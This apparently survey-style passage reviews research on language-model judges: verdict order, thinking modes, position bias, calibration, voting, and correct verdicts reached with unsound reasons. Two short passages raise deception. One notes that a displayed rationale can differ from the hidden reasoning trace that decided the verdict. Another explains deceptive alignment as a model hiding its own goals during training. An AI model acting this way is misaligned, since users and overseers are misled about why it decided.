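Zhu and colleagues tested the order by training two 7B models on 3,500 examples, one to give scores first and the other to explain first. The scores-first model agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 75.87% of the 5,000 test pairs and the explanation-first model on 75.54%, a difference of about 17 pairs, which is well within chance. Explaining first did reduce the model's tendency to favour the first response. More data and a larger model affected agreement far more than the order did. Training the scores-first model on 100,000 examples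 raised agreement to 83.71%, and using a 33B model with the original 3,500 examples raised it to 85.38%.

The training data may have put the explanation-first model at a disadvantage. In the example Zhu and colleagues print, GPT-4 writes that one response is incomplete, "hence the low score", and ends with the other, which "receives a perfect score". GPT-4 appears to have written this explanation to justify scores it had already given. A student model that learns to write such text before the scores is imitating a justification rather than the reasoning that leads to a decision.

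JudgeLM also shows that a verdict-first judge can do well on PandaLM's test of 999 human-labeled pairs. Without training on PandaLM's data, JudgeLM-7B matched the human labels on 65.1% of the pairs and JudgeLM-33B on 75.2%, compared with 59.3% for PandaLM-7B and 66.5% for GPT-4.

Reference answers seem to help when the judge has them before choosing. With a reference answer in the prompt during training and testing, the 7B model's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.87% to 80.15%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because GPT-4 also judged the pairs again with the references, which changed many of its verdicts. PandaLM writes its reference answer last, so it can't use that answer when choosing.

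Auto-J writes a section on the key factors that distinguish the responses before it gives its final decision. In the Thanksgiving email example, the user has to read more than 200 words to reach that decision.

Li and colleagues checked whether writing explanations made Auto-J more accurate. They trained a second model on the same pairwise examples to output only the decision. It agreed with the human labels on 55.0% of the Eval-P pairs, compared with 54.8% for Auto-J, a difference of about three pairs out of 1,392. They conclude that producing explanations did not reduce Auto-J's accuracy, but they don't claim that it helped. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since Auto-J also learned to grade single responses.

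A scalar reward model trained on the same pairs agreed with 54.5% of the human labels. It could hardly have scored above 73%, because 27% of the labels were ties and such models almost never give two responses exactly equal scores.

The decision-only model learned to compare responses from just 3,436 pairs, while PandaLM's label-only version apparently failed with 300,000. Li and colleagues started from a larger and newer model that already had chat training, which may explain some of the difference. They also kept only examples on which GPT-4 agreed with existing human labels. But their result makes it unlikely that a judge needs written reasons to learn from verdicts, and strengthens the suspicion that something went wrong in PandaLM's label-only run.

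### Direct and reasoned verdicts from the same model

Results for general-purpose models look more favourable to explanation. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, studied how closely ChatGPT's ratings of individual texts correlated with human ratings. Asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings improved the correlation consistently, while forcing it to give only a number gave a lower one. Having the model first write its own evaluation steps did not always help. These results come from a 2023 chatbot rating single texts, so they are weak evidence of how well current models choose between two responses.

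Some newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can switch it off, which makes it easier to compare direct and reasoned verdicts from the same model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in per cent with thinking off and then on.

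| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The 4B model gained 10.5 points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, and from hard chat, where the worse response may look better at first. The model had almost no room to improve on ordinary chat. The smallest model did worse than random guessing on hard chat and safety, both with and without thinking. It also failed to give a verdict in the required format on 13.9% of the reasoning pairs with thinking, compared with 7.5% without.

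Jayarao and colleagues also counted how often each mode was right when the other was wrong. On hard chat, thinking corrected the 4B model's direct verdict on 22.5% of pairs and replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one on 4.0%. On reasoning, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. These reasoning figures imply that the direct verdicts were right on 81.6% of pairs, not the 77.1% in the main results, so the gain from thinking may be closer to 15 points than 19. The researchers don't explain the difference, which may come from how they weighted the mathematics and code pairs.

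Thinking increased the 4B model's computation by about 80%, but extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Combining three direct verdicts tripled the computation and added less than one point to average accuracy. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took eight times as much computation as the plain prompt and added 4.5 points. A reference answer written by the stronger model Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about six points with 40% more computation, though the 40% presumably excludes the computation used to write the reference.

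On safety, a written list of criteria worked better than thinking. It raised the 4B model to 95.3% and the 1.7B model to 84.5%, but slightly lowered the 0.6B model's score. The criteria describe what a proper refusal looks like and penalise refusing a harmless request. Jayarao and colleagues argue that safety judgements mostly involve applying a policy, and a model can't work out the details of a policy it hasn't seen.

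They then tried to mislead the 4B model. In one test they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, and in another they had a different model pad out the worse response. Turning thinking on raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 86.6% to 91.8% for the popularity claim and from 73.9% to 83.5% for padding. On average, thinking made the model more robust to every kind of bias they tried, as the researchers say, but it didn't help in every category. When they labelled a response as the work of ChatGPT or a human expert, consistency on hard chat fell from 85.7% to 83.7% with thinking on.

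Accuracy also improved in languages other than English. On a sample of pairs in 23 languages, the average rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, again mostly on reasoning and hard chat.

### When reasoning does not help

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the two modes in Qwen 3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. They too found the largest gains in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and in some cases accuracy fell.

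After reading individual cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when the judge has to check something, such as the steps of a proof. It changes little when the better response is already clear, and it can do harm when the model brings in irrelevant considerations. In the egg example, a judge that reasoned at length might bring up cholesterol and mark down a correct answer for not mentioning it. This account fits the benchmark results, but it rests on selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how often irrelevant considerations caused the errors.

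Zhang and colleagues train a router that decides for each pair whether to turn reasoning on. The router is trained to get as many verdicts right as possible while keeping average compute within a limit. Because users may later send different kinds of pairs, training counts a wrong verdict exp(1/τ) times as much as a right one, where τ is a setting the researchers choose. The factor is 2.7 at τ = 1 and 7.4 at τ = 0.5. A similar weighting emphasises the pairs that use more compute when training checks the limit. Zhang and colleagues report that this router outperformed simpler ones when the test data differed from the training data.

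In Jayarao and colleagues' results, at least one of the 4B model's two modes was right on 82.8% of hard chat pairs, so a perfect router would beat constant thinking by four points. On ordinary chat and reasoning, it would gain about two points. For a model like this, routing would mainly save compute, since direct verdicts are already right on 95% of ordinary chat pairs.

Current models may also gain little from reasoning for longer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at their default reasoning effort and at a low setting. The judges classified accuracy rather than choosing between two responses. They were right 96.5% of the time at the default setting and 96.4% at the low one. About four-fifths of the errors came from items the researchers class as ambiguous, on which the judges were right 64.2% of the time at the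 default setting and 64.5% at the low one. More reasoning can't help much when the correct label is itself doubtful. The low setting still allows some reasoning, so the result doesn't show that these judges could do without it.

Differences in training can also confuse the comparison. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), both judges learned by imitating examples, but the reasoning judge then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded good judgements. If it is more accurate, the extra training may be the reason. Switching thinking on and off in one model avoids this problem, but developers train thinking modes mainly on problems such as mathematics, so the large gains there may not carry over to a judge that writes a sentence or two before choosing.

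Some developers still leave out the rationale. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), each judge returns only a verdict and a probability for every allowed label. The system accepts confident verdicts and passes uncertain ones on for further judging.

### Models that think and then explain

Reasoning models complicate the distinction between verdict-first and rationale-first because they can write two explanations. The first is the thinking text, or trace, which the user may not see. The visible answer comes afterwards and may contain a verdict and a separate rationale. If t is the trace and the visible answer begins with the verdict, the probability of the whole output is

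p(t | q) × p(v | q, t) × p(r | q, t, v)

When a model writes a reasoning trace and then gives its verdict before its rationale, the trace can affect the choice but the rationale can't. If the rationale comes before the verdict, both can affect it, but the model may already have settled on a winner in the trace.

Removing the displayed rationale is therefore a different experiment from switching off thinking. Jayarao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues switched off thinking. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the rationale by telling judges to output only their decision. Most became less consistent, but on the harder pairs a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly, possibly because some of them still reasoned in a trace. An instruction about the visible answer doesn't necessarily stop a model from thinking first. Leaving out the explanation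 also saves less computation for such a model than for JudgeLM, because it still has to generate the trace.

The displayed rationale can differ from the reasoning in the trace. A model might work out in its trace that boiling an egg for four minutes leaves the yolk liquid, choose response 1, and then give "clearer and more concise" as the reason. A user who sees only the answer would think the choice was about style, even though the reasoning about the yolk may have decided the verdict.

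## Swapped order, repeated runs and confidence

A judge model that reasons before it chooses can still pick a different winner when the two responses are swapped, which leaves the tester with two verdicts and two rationales for one pair. The order-swap rule, which Wang and colleagues used when testing PandaLM, counts conflicting verdicts as a tie.

### What the rule does to accuracy

Suppose humans have picked a winner for each of 100 pairs. A judge agrees with them in both orders on 60 pairs, disagrees in both orders on 15, and changes its verdict when the order is swapped on 25. Each changed verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so accuracy in a single order averages 60 + 25/2, or 72.5%. If changed verdicts are treated as ties, all 25 count as errors, because humans picked a winner for every pair, and accuracy falls to 60%. But on the 75 pairs where the judge still picks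 a winner, it is right 80% of the time.

A simple model shows which verdicts flip when the two responses swap places. Let d be the judge's preference for response 1 in log-odds, leaving position aside, and let b be the boost a response gets from coming first. The log-odds for response 1 are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. These have opposite signs only if |d| < |b|. A tie recorded after a flip therefore means the judge's preference was weaker than its position bias, and the two responses may still differ clearly in quality.

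Humans marked 105 of PandaLM's 999 test pairs as ties. Across the ten pairings of models, PandaLM-7B gave a total of 297 tie verdicts, GPT-3.5 gave 318 and GPT-4 gave 330. Even if PandaLM-7B's ties include all 105 true ones, the other 192 are wrong, so its accuracy can be at most 80.8% (807 of 999). The same calculation gives GPT-4 a maximum of 77.5%.

At least 225 of GPT-4's 335 errors were false ties. When GPT-4 named a winner, it was right at least 559 times out of 669, or 84%. PandaLM-7B was right at least 69% of the time when it named a winner, and it could have reached 84% only if all 297 of its ties were wrong. So the 7-point gap in accuracy probably understates how much better GPT-4 was at naming winners. The counts don't show how many ties came from conflicting verdicts, because these judges can also answer "tie" outright.

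Counting a pair as a tie when swapping the order changes the winner does less harm if the verdicts are used to rank models. Each model wins once across the two orders, so counting the pair as a tie leaves the difference between wins and losses unchanged.

Newer judges also flip their verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped, even when they write a rationale first and have to name a winner. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on 139 difficult pairs. The worse answer in each pair contained a planted error, such as a missing exception to a rule, and the better one had a minor flaw. They report average accuracy and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. The flip rate is twice the difference between these figures.

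| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Changed verdict | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 71.2% | 10% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 66.2% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 65.7% | 11% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 62.6% | 15% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 58.3% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 51.1% | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 38.8% | 25% | 37% |

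Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong in both orders equally often, so Llama's lower average accuracy comes entirely from changed verdicts.

A judge that guesses at random will be right in both orders on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first response will be right in both orders on none. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in both orders on 66.4% of pairs. On JudgeBench-Pro, a version with added material meant to trigger biases, it was right in both orders on 15.6%. The average drop across the seven judges was 30.7 points. The judges ranked similarly on this measure across six benchmarks, so a swap test on one set of pairs gives some idea of which judges will do better on another.

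### Two rationales for one pair

When swapping the order flips the verdict, the judge has written a rationale for each response. With the two answers about boiling an egg, the judge might choose the 12-minute answer in one order because four minutes leaves the yolk liquid, and the four-minute answer in the other because it is friendly and mentions protein. If one response is better, one of the rationales supports the worse one. Neither supports a tie, so a tester who records a tie has no rationale for that verdict.

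Reading both rationales can still help. If they contradict each other about a fact, such as whether four minutes sets the yolk, at least one is false and the reader can check the fact. If both are true but stress different qualities, the reader has to decide which quality matters more.

Someone who sees only one order can't tell which verdicts would change if the responses were swapped. In the 100-pair example, that person would read an average of 27.5 rationales for the wrong response, 12.5 of them from pairs whose verdict would change. Testers rarely compare the rationales from the two orders. Li, Liu and colleagues, for example, left out the rationales from the swapped order when they scored rationale quality.

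### Consistency across a set of responses

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measures consistency without human labels. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six responses each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge compares every pair in both orders. Let y(i, j) be 1 if it prefers response i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge always has y(i, j) = −y(j, i). Intra-pair instability, or IPI, is the share of pairs on which this fails:

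IPI = (pairs where y(i, j) ≠ −y(j, i)) / 15

The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking of the six responses, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits. If it gives those same preferences in both presentation orders, removing the contradiction takes two changes, because the verdict on one pair has to be reversed in both orders.

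The easy set uses responses from six models of different ability. In the hard set, all six responses come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality. The researchers ran each judge once with an explanation before the verdict and once with the verdict alone. The table lists the two results in that order.

| Judge | Easy IPI, % | Hard IPI, % | Hard TOV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 → 8.2 | 25.0 → 24.4 | 4.1 → 4.2 |
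| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 → 9.5 | 26.9 → 26.6 | 4.4 → 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 → 10.6 | 33.1 → 35.0 | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 → 12.9 | 38.8 → 38.6 | 6.1 → 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 → 14.2 | 39.6 → 41.3 | 6.4 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 → 18.0 | 41.3 → 64.9 | 6.4 → 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 → 19.1 | 41.5 → 55.0 | 6.6 → 8.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 → 15.2 | 43.6 → 44.7 | 6.7 → 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 → 14.1 | 46.0 → 41.7 | 7.8 → 6.9 |
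| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 → 29.6 | 46.4 → 55.9 | 7.7 → 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 → 12.9 | 46.7 → 34.9 | 7.4 → 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 → 15.2 | 50.2 → 41.7 | 7.9 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 → 36.4 | 57.3 → 62.5 | 8.9 → 9.6 |

The paper's abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That matches Gemini's result, but GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 43.6% of the hard pairs.

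On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, some only slightly. The largest improvements came from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, two of the least consistent judges when they wrote explanations. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' view that only the strongest judges can do without an explanation.

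A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that called every pair a tie would score zero on both measures, so some of the improvements might come from extra ties. Across the 13 judges, though, IPI had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known answers.

Most of the TOV comes from flipped pairs rather than cycles. Every inconsistent pair needs at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 × IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that minimum is 3.75, and its TOV with explanations is 4.08. The difference, about a third of a change per question, comes from cycles and other conflicts. But TOV can miss some cycles, because a flipped pair can be resolved in whichever direction fits the ranking.

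Humans were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. But the researchers gave the two orders to different people, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as the effect of order. They are not directly comparable with the inconsistency of a single model judging a pair twice.

Randomness explains little of the models' instability. When the researchers ran 800 pairs 20 times each, individual verdicts matched the most common verdict for their pair about 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree by chance on at most about 6% of pairs. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, had almost no effect. Qwen3-4B's IPI on the hard set stayed between 37.8% and 37.9% at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Testing a model's consistency therefore requires swapping the responses, not just repeating the same prompt.

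The researchers attribute the instability to "situational preference", meaning that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of responses to the same question. Having the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair cut IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. This supports part of their explanation, but most of the instability remained. Changing criteria between pairs also can't explain why a judge reverses its choice when the same two responses are swapped, unless the swap changes the criteria.

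### Confidence before and after a rationale

A judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict being right. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at other confidence levels.

When the model gives its verdict before its rationale, software can read its confidence from the probability of the verdict token. That probability is much less informative when the rationale comes first, because once the model has written "so response 1 is more accurate", it assigns almost no probability to response 2, however close the comparison was.

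Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing by placing the possible verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 and computing the standard deviation of the model's probability distribution over them. For GPT-4o choosing between two responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without an explanation to 0.002 with one. For a two-way choice with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so 0.065 corresponds to a 99.6% probability for one response and 0.002 to more than 99.999%. Llama-3.1-8B narrowed less, from 0.318 to 0.215, or roughly from 89% to 95%.

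These probabilities also offer another way to settle verdicts that change with the order of the responses. Suppose a judge gives response 1 a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The order-swap rule records a tie, but averaging the two gives response 1 a 65% chance, which makes it the winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared this averaging with taking the most likely verdict in each order and combining the two verdicts. A tie earned half a point. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

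| Judge | Likeliest, with explanation | Averaged, with explanation | Likeliest, direct | Averaged, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 74.2 | 58.9 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6 | 69.7 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

Averaging helped in all eight comparisons, but it added only 0.2 points for GPT-4o after an explanation, when hardly any spread was left. The smaller models still did better overall with an explanation. The researchers generated only one explanation per prompt, so these averages don't cover other explanations the judge might have written.

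### Voting over several rationales

Recovering that wider uncertainty takes several runs. In the earlier egg example, the judge had a 72.5% chance of choosing response 1 across all the rationales it might write, but no single run would show that number. A tester can estimate it by sampling N rationales and counting the verdicts:

estimated confidence = (runs that choose response 1) / N

With ten runs, the standard error of this estimate is √(0.725 × 0.275 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, so a count of seven out of ten is a rough guide.

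Voting over repeated runs makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. If each run independently has a 72.5% chance of being right, a majority of nine runs is right about 93% of the time, but if each run has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 27% of the time. Runs that show the responses in the same order also share the same position bias, so a tester should divide the runs between both orders. A 7–3 vote produces seven rationales for one response and three for the other, and a reader who sees only one from the majority won't know about the split.

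Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared three sources of confidence in judges that reason before giving a verdict. The judge could state its own confidence, or the researchers could take the majority's share of ten sampled verdicts. The third method was a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. One of their measures was expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

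ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in group m) × |accuracy in m − average confidence in m|

For example, suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and right on 80% of those, a gap of 15 points. It is 65% confident in the other 40 and right on 60% of those, a gap of 5 points. Its ECE is the weighted average of the two gaps, 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. The table gives the ECE in points on a set of human preferences and on RewardBench (RB). The J1 models are versions trained specifically for judging.

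| Judge | Stated | Ten votes | Probe | Stated, RB | Ten votes, RB | Probe, RB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 16.6 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama 70B | 12.1 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 19.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 24.9 | 12.8 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 18.8 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 12.0 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 14.0 |

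Voting worked well for the Qwen judges on human preferences but badly for most of the Llama judges. On JudgeBench, the Llama votes were overconfident and the Qwen votes underconfident. If a judge makes the same mistake in all ten runs, the votes show strong agreement on a wrong answer.

The probe did well on human preferences partly because its training data came from the same collection. It was also tested on two benchmarks that were new to it. On JudgeBench, it gave the lowest error for all six judges, but on RewardBench it did worse than stated confidence for every judge. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench result to the probe's cautious estimates. RewardBench is fairly easy for these judges, so a judge that always states very high confidence looks well calibrated there.

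Ten votes take about ten times as much computing as the probe, which needs only one run of the judge. At the speed of JudgeLM's 7B model, ten runs with explanations over 5,000 pairs would take about 67 hours on one processor. Unlike voting, however, the probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

### Panels of different judges

Votes can also come from different models, whose mistakes may overlap less. This gave small gains on SAGE, where a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B had a hard-set IPI of 24.5%, against 25.0% for its best member. Debate between several copies of one model gave mixed results, raising Qwen3-4B's IPI from 38.6% to 65.1% but lowering Qwen3-30B's from 64.9% to 51.8%.

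A simple majority vote also ignores how reliable each judge is. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses human-labelled pairs to learn how to convert a panel's votes into a probability. In its experiments, keeping the weak judges usually gave better-calibrated probabilities than removing them. A judge that is usually wrong in a predictable way is still useful, because the calibration step can learn to correct for its errors.

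*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each extra judge makes that step harder, because there are more combinations of votes to learn from the same human labels. Three judges choosing between two responses can vote in eight ways, and five judges can vote in 32. If ties are allowed, five judges can vote in 243 ways, and a few hundred labelled pairs would leave many of those combinations with almost no examples.

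When people disagree, a single correct label may be the wrong target. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to match the distribution of human judgements. If 60 of 100 people prefer the shorter answer, the judge should give it 60%. More runs or a larger panel should not push that number towards 100%, because it describes how people are divided.

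## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge model can pick the better response without identifying why it is better, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. Suppose a judge identifies the real reason in 55% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets the first 55% right along with half of the other 45%, so its label accuracy is 77.5%. Lucky guesses account for 22.5 of those 77.5 points, so 29% of its correct verdicts lack a sound reason.

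The same sum works for any judge that either finds the reason or guesses. If k is the share of pairs on which it finds the reason,

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

lucky share of correct verdicts = (1 − accuracy) / accuracy

The second line holds because guesses are right as often as they are wrong, so there is one lucky verdict for every error. At 90% accuracy, 11% of correct verdicts are lucky, and at 65% accuracy, 54% are.

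### Why mathematics is different

Guessing adds little to a model's score when a question has many possible answers. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A model that solves 55% of such problems and guesses on the rest will score about 55.05%, and fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers will be lucky guesses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, who gave the French Revolution example, looked for this difference in real models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each model's working with a reference solution, and they describe the rate of right answers with invalid reasoning as extremely low. They then had models judge pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts chose between two responses and wrote down their reasons. The rationale was flawed in 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini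 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. The researchers say the problem affects 20–30% of correct verdicts, but only Gemini's figure falls in that range.

The two tasks were graded differently, which probably exaggerates the contrast. A mathematical solution passed if its steps were valid, while a judge's rationale passed if it resembled the experts' criticisms, so a good reason that no expert had mentioned could count as a flaw.

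Guessing also accounts for only part of these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on about 80%, so the formula predicts that lucky guesses make up 22% and 24% of their correct verdicts. The rest may come from the standard used to judge the reasons, or from shortcuts that work better than guessing. If better responses tend to be longer, a judge that always picks the longer one will be right more than half the time without having a good reason for any of those verdicts.

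Developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer itself. A comparison of two responses can't be rewritten that way, so the alternative is to check the rationale. To do that, a language model seems to need a human example to compare it with. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 rationales as correct or incorrect. When they asked GPT-5-mini whether each rationale was correct, it agreed with 24 of their labels, no better than chance. When it measured how closely each rationale's main points matched the experts' criticisms, it agreed with 42.

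### Counting the experts' reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the experts' reasons a judge finds. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, took 1,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3, divided equally between code, science, general conversation and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the experts' comments on each pair into single points. It kept specific faults and discarded praise, vague remarks, repetitions and statements that contradicted each other. Each pair had three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

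Each judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and scores every possible match from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the judge made the same point with the same evidence, and 0 means that it missed the point, contradicted it or was too vague. Let s(i, j) be the score for human point i and judge's reason j. Each point and each reason can appear in only one match, and the measure uses the set of matches with the highest total:

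S = max Σ s(i, j), over all one-to-one matchings

rationale consistency = average over all pairs of S / (number of human points)

Suppose the experts made two points. The judge's first reason scores 1 on point A and 0.75 on point B, and its second reason scores 0.75 on point A and 0 on point B. Matching the first reason to A and the second to B gives a total of 1. Matching the first to B and the second to A gives 1.5, so the judge's score for this pair is 1.5/2, or 75%. The one-to-one rule stops a judge from earning credit for several points with one broad remark, such as "response B follows the instructions better".

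The measure is a form of recall, so extra reasons don't lower the judge's score, though they take up space on its list. The limit of five reasons keeps the judge from listing every reason it can generate. It also caps the score at 5/7, or 71%, on a pair with seven human points.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips that say playing in advance relieves stress, and gives a "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags, and response B offers three short advertisements that name Tips. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, preferred B.

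| Experts' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names Tips | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

Both models score perfectly on the verdict, but o3 recovers three of the four reasons and o3-mini recovers none. o3-mini's reasons included that B labels its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates its options clearly. It accepted B's claim about length without counting the characters.

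The example also shows two weaknesses in the measure. The last of the four points is a fault in B, the winning response, and o3 gets a quarter of the available credit for noticing it. Noticing it shows care, but it can't be a reason for choosing B. The point about length is also debatable. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters only if the hashtags count, and the user never said whether the limit was in characters or words.

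Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, which means it found fewer than two of an average of 4.4 points per pair. The newest models in the test dated from late 2025, so current judges may do better. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro had clearly higher rationale consistency than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 on rationale consistency.

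The researchers call this pattern "deceptive alignment", which is confusing because in AI safety research the term usually refers to a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change them. A judge can praise emoji and happen to pick the right advertisement without having a hidden goal.

The scores are stable. When DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model, the results were nearly identical, with an R² of 0.983. A second test, built from 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators, produced a similar ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

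### Passing or failing the whole rationale

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test in which a rationale either passes or fails. A language model identifies the deciding factors in a reference rationale, then checks whether the judge's rationale names them. In the paper's example, a user says that they froze during a presentation. The judge picks response A because its bulleted list is easy to scan. The reference rationale also supports A, but because it comforts the user while B is clinical and insensitive. The judge's rationale therefore fails, even though its verdict is correct.

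Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail in this way:

spurious correctness = (correct verdicts whose rationale fails) / (all correct verdicts)

If a judge picks the right response on 75 of 100 pairs but its rationale fails on 30 of those 75, its spurious correctness is 40%. It has both the right verdict and an accepted reason on the other 45.

The table shows label accuracy and then spurious correctness, both as percentages, for some of the models Lai and colleagues tested. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference are two other sets of labelled comparisons.

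| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 / 5.6 | 92.0 / 1.7 | 62.7 / 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 / 11.7 | 92.6 / 3.4 | 64.7 / 6.9 |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5 / 20.5 | 93.4 / 10.3 | 66.6 / 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 / 12.5 | 93.1 / 5.1 | 68.7 / 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 / 15.7 | 91.6 / 9.4 | 69.2 / 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 / 29.5 | 91.9 / 18.9 | 66.8 / 26.2 |
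| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 / 24.9 | 90.2 / 13.9 | 66.4 / 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 / 37.9 | 90.6 / 16.2 | 64.5 / 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5 / 34.9 | 87.8 / 19.3 | 61.5 / 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 / 44.8 | 85.3 / 27.4 | 60.4 / 44.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
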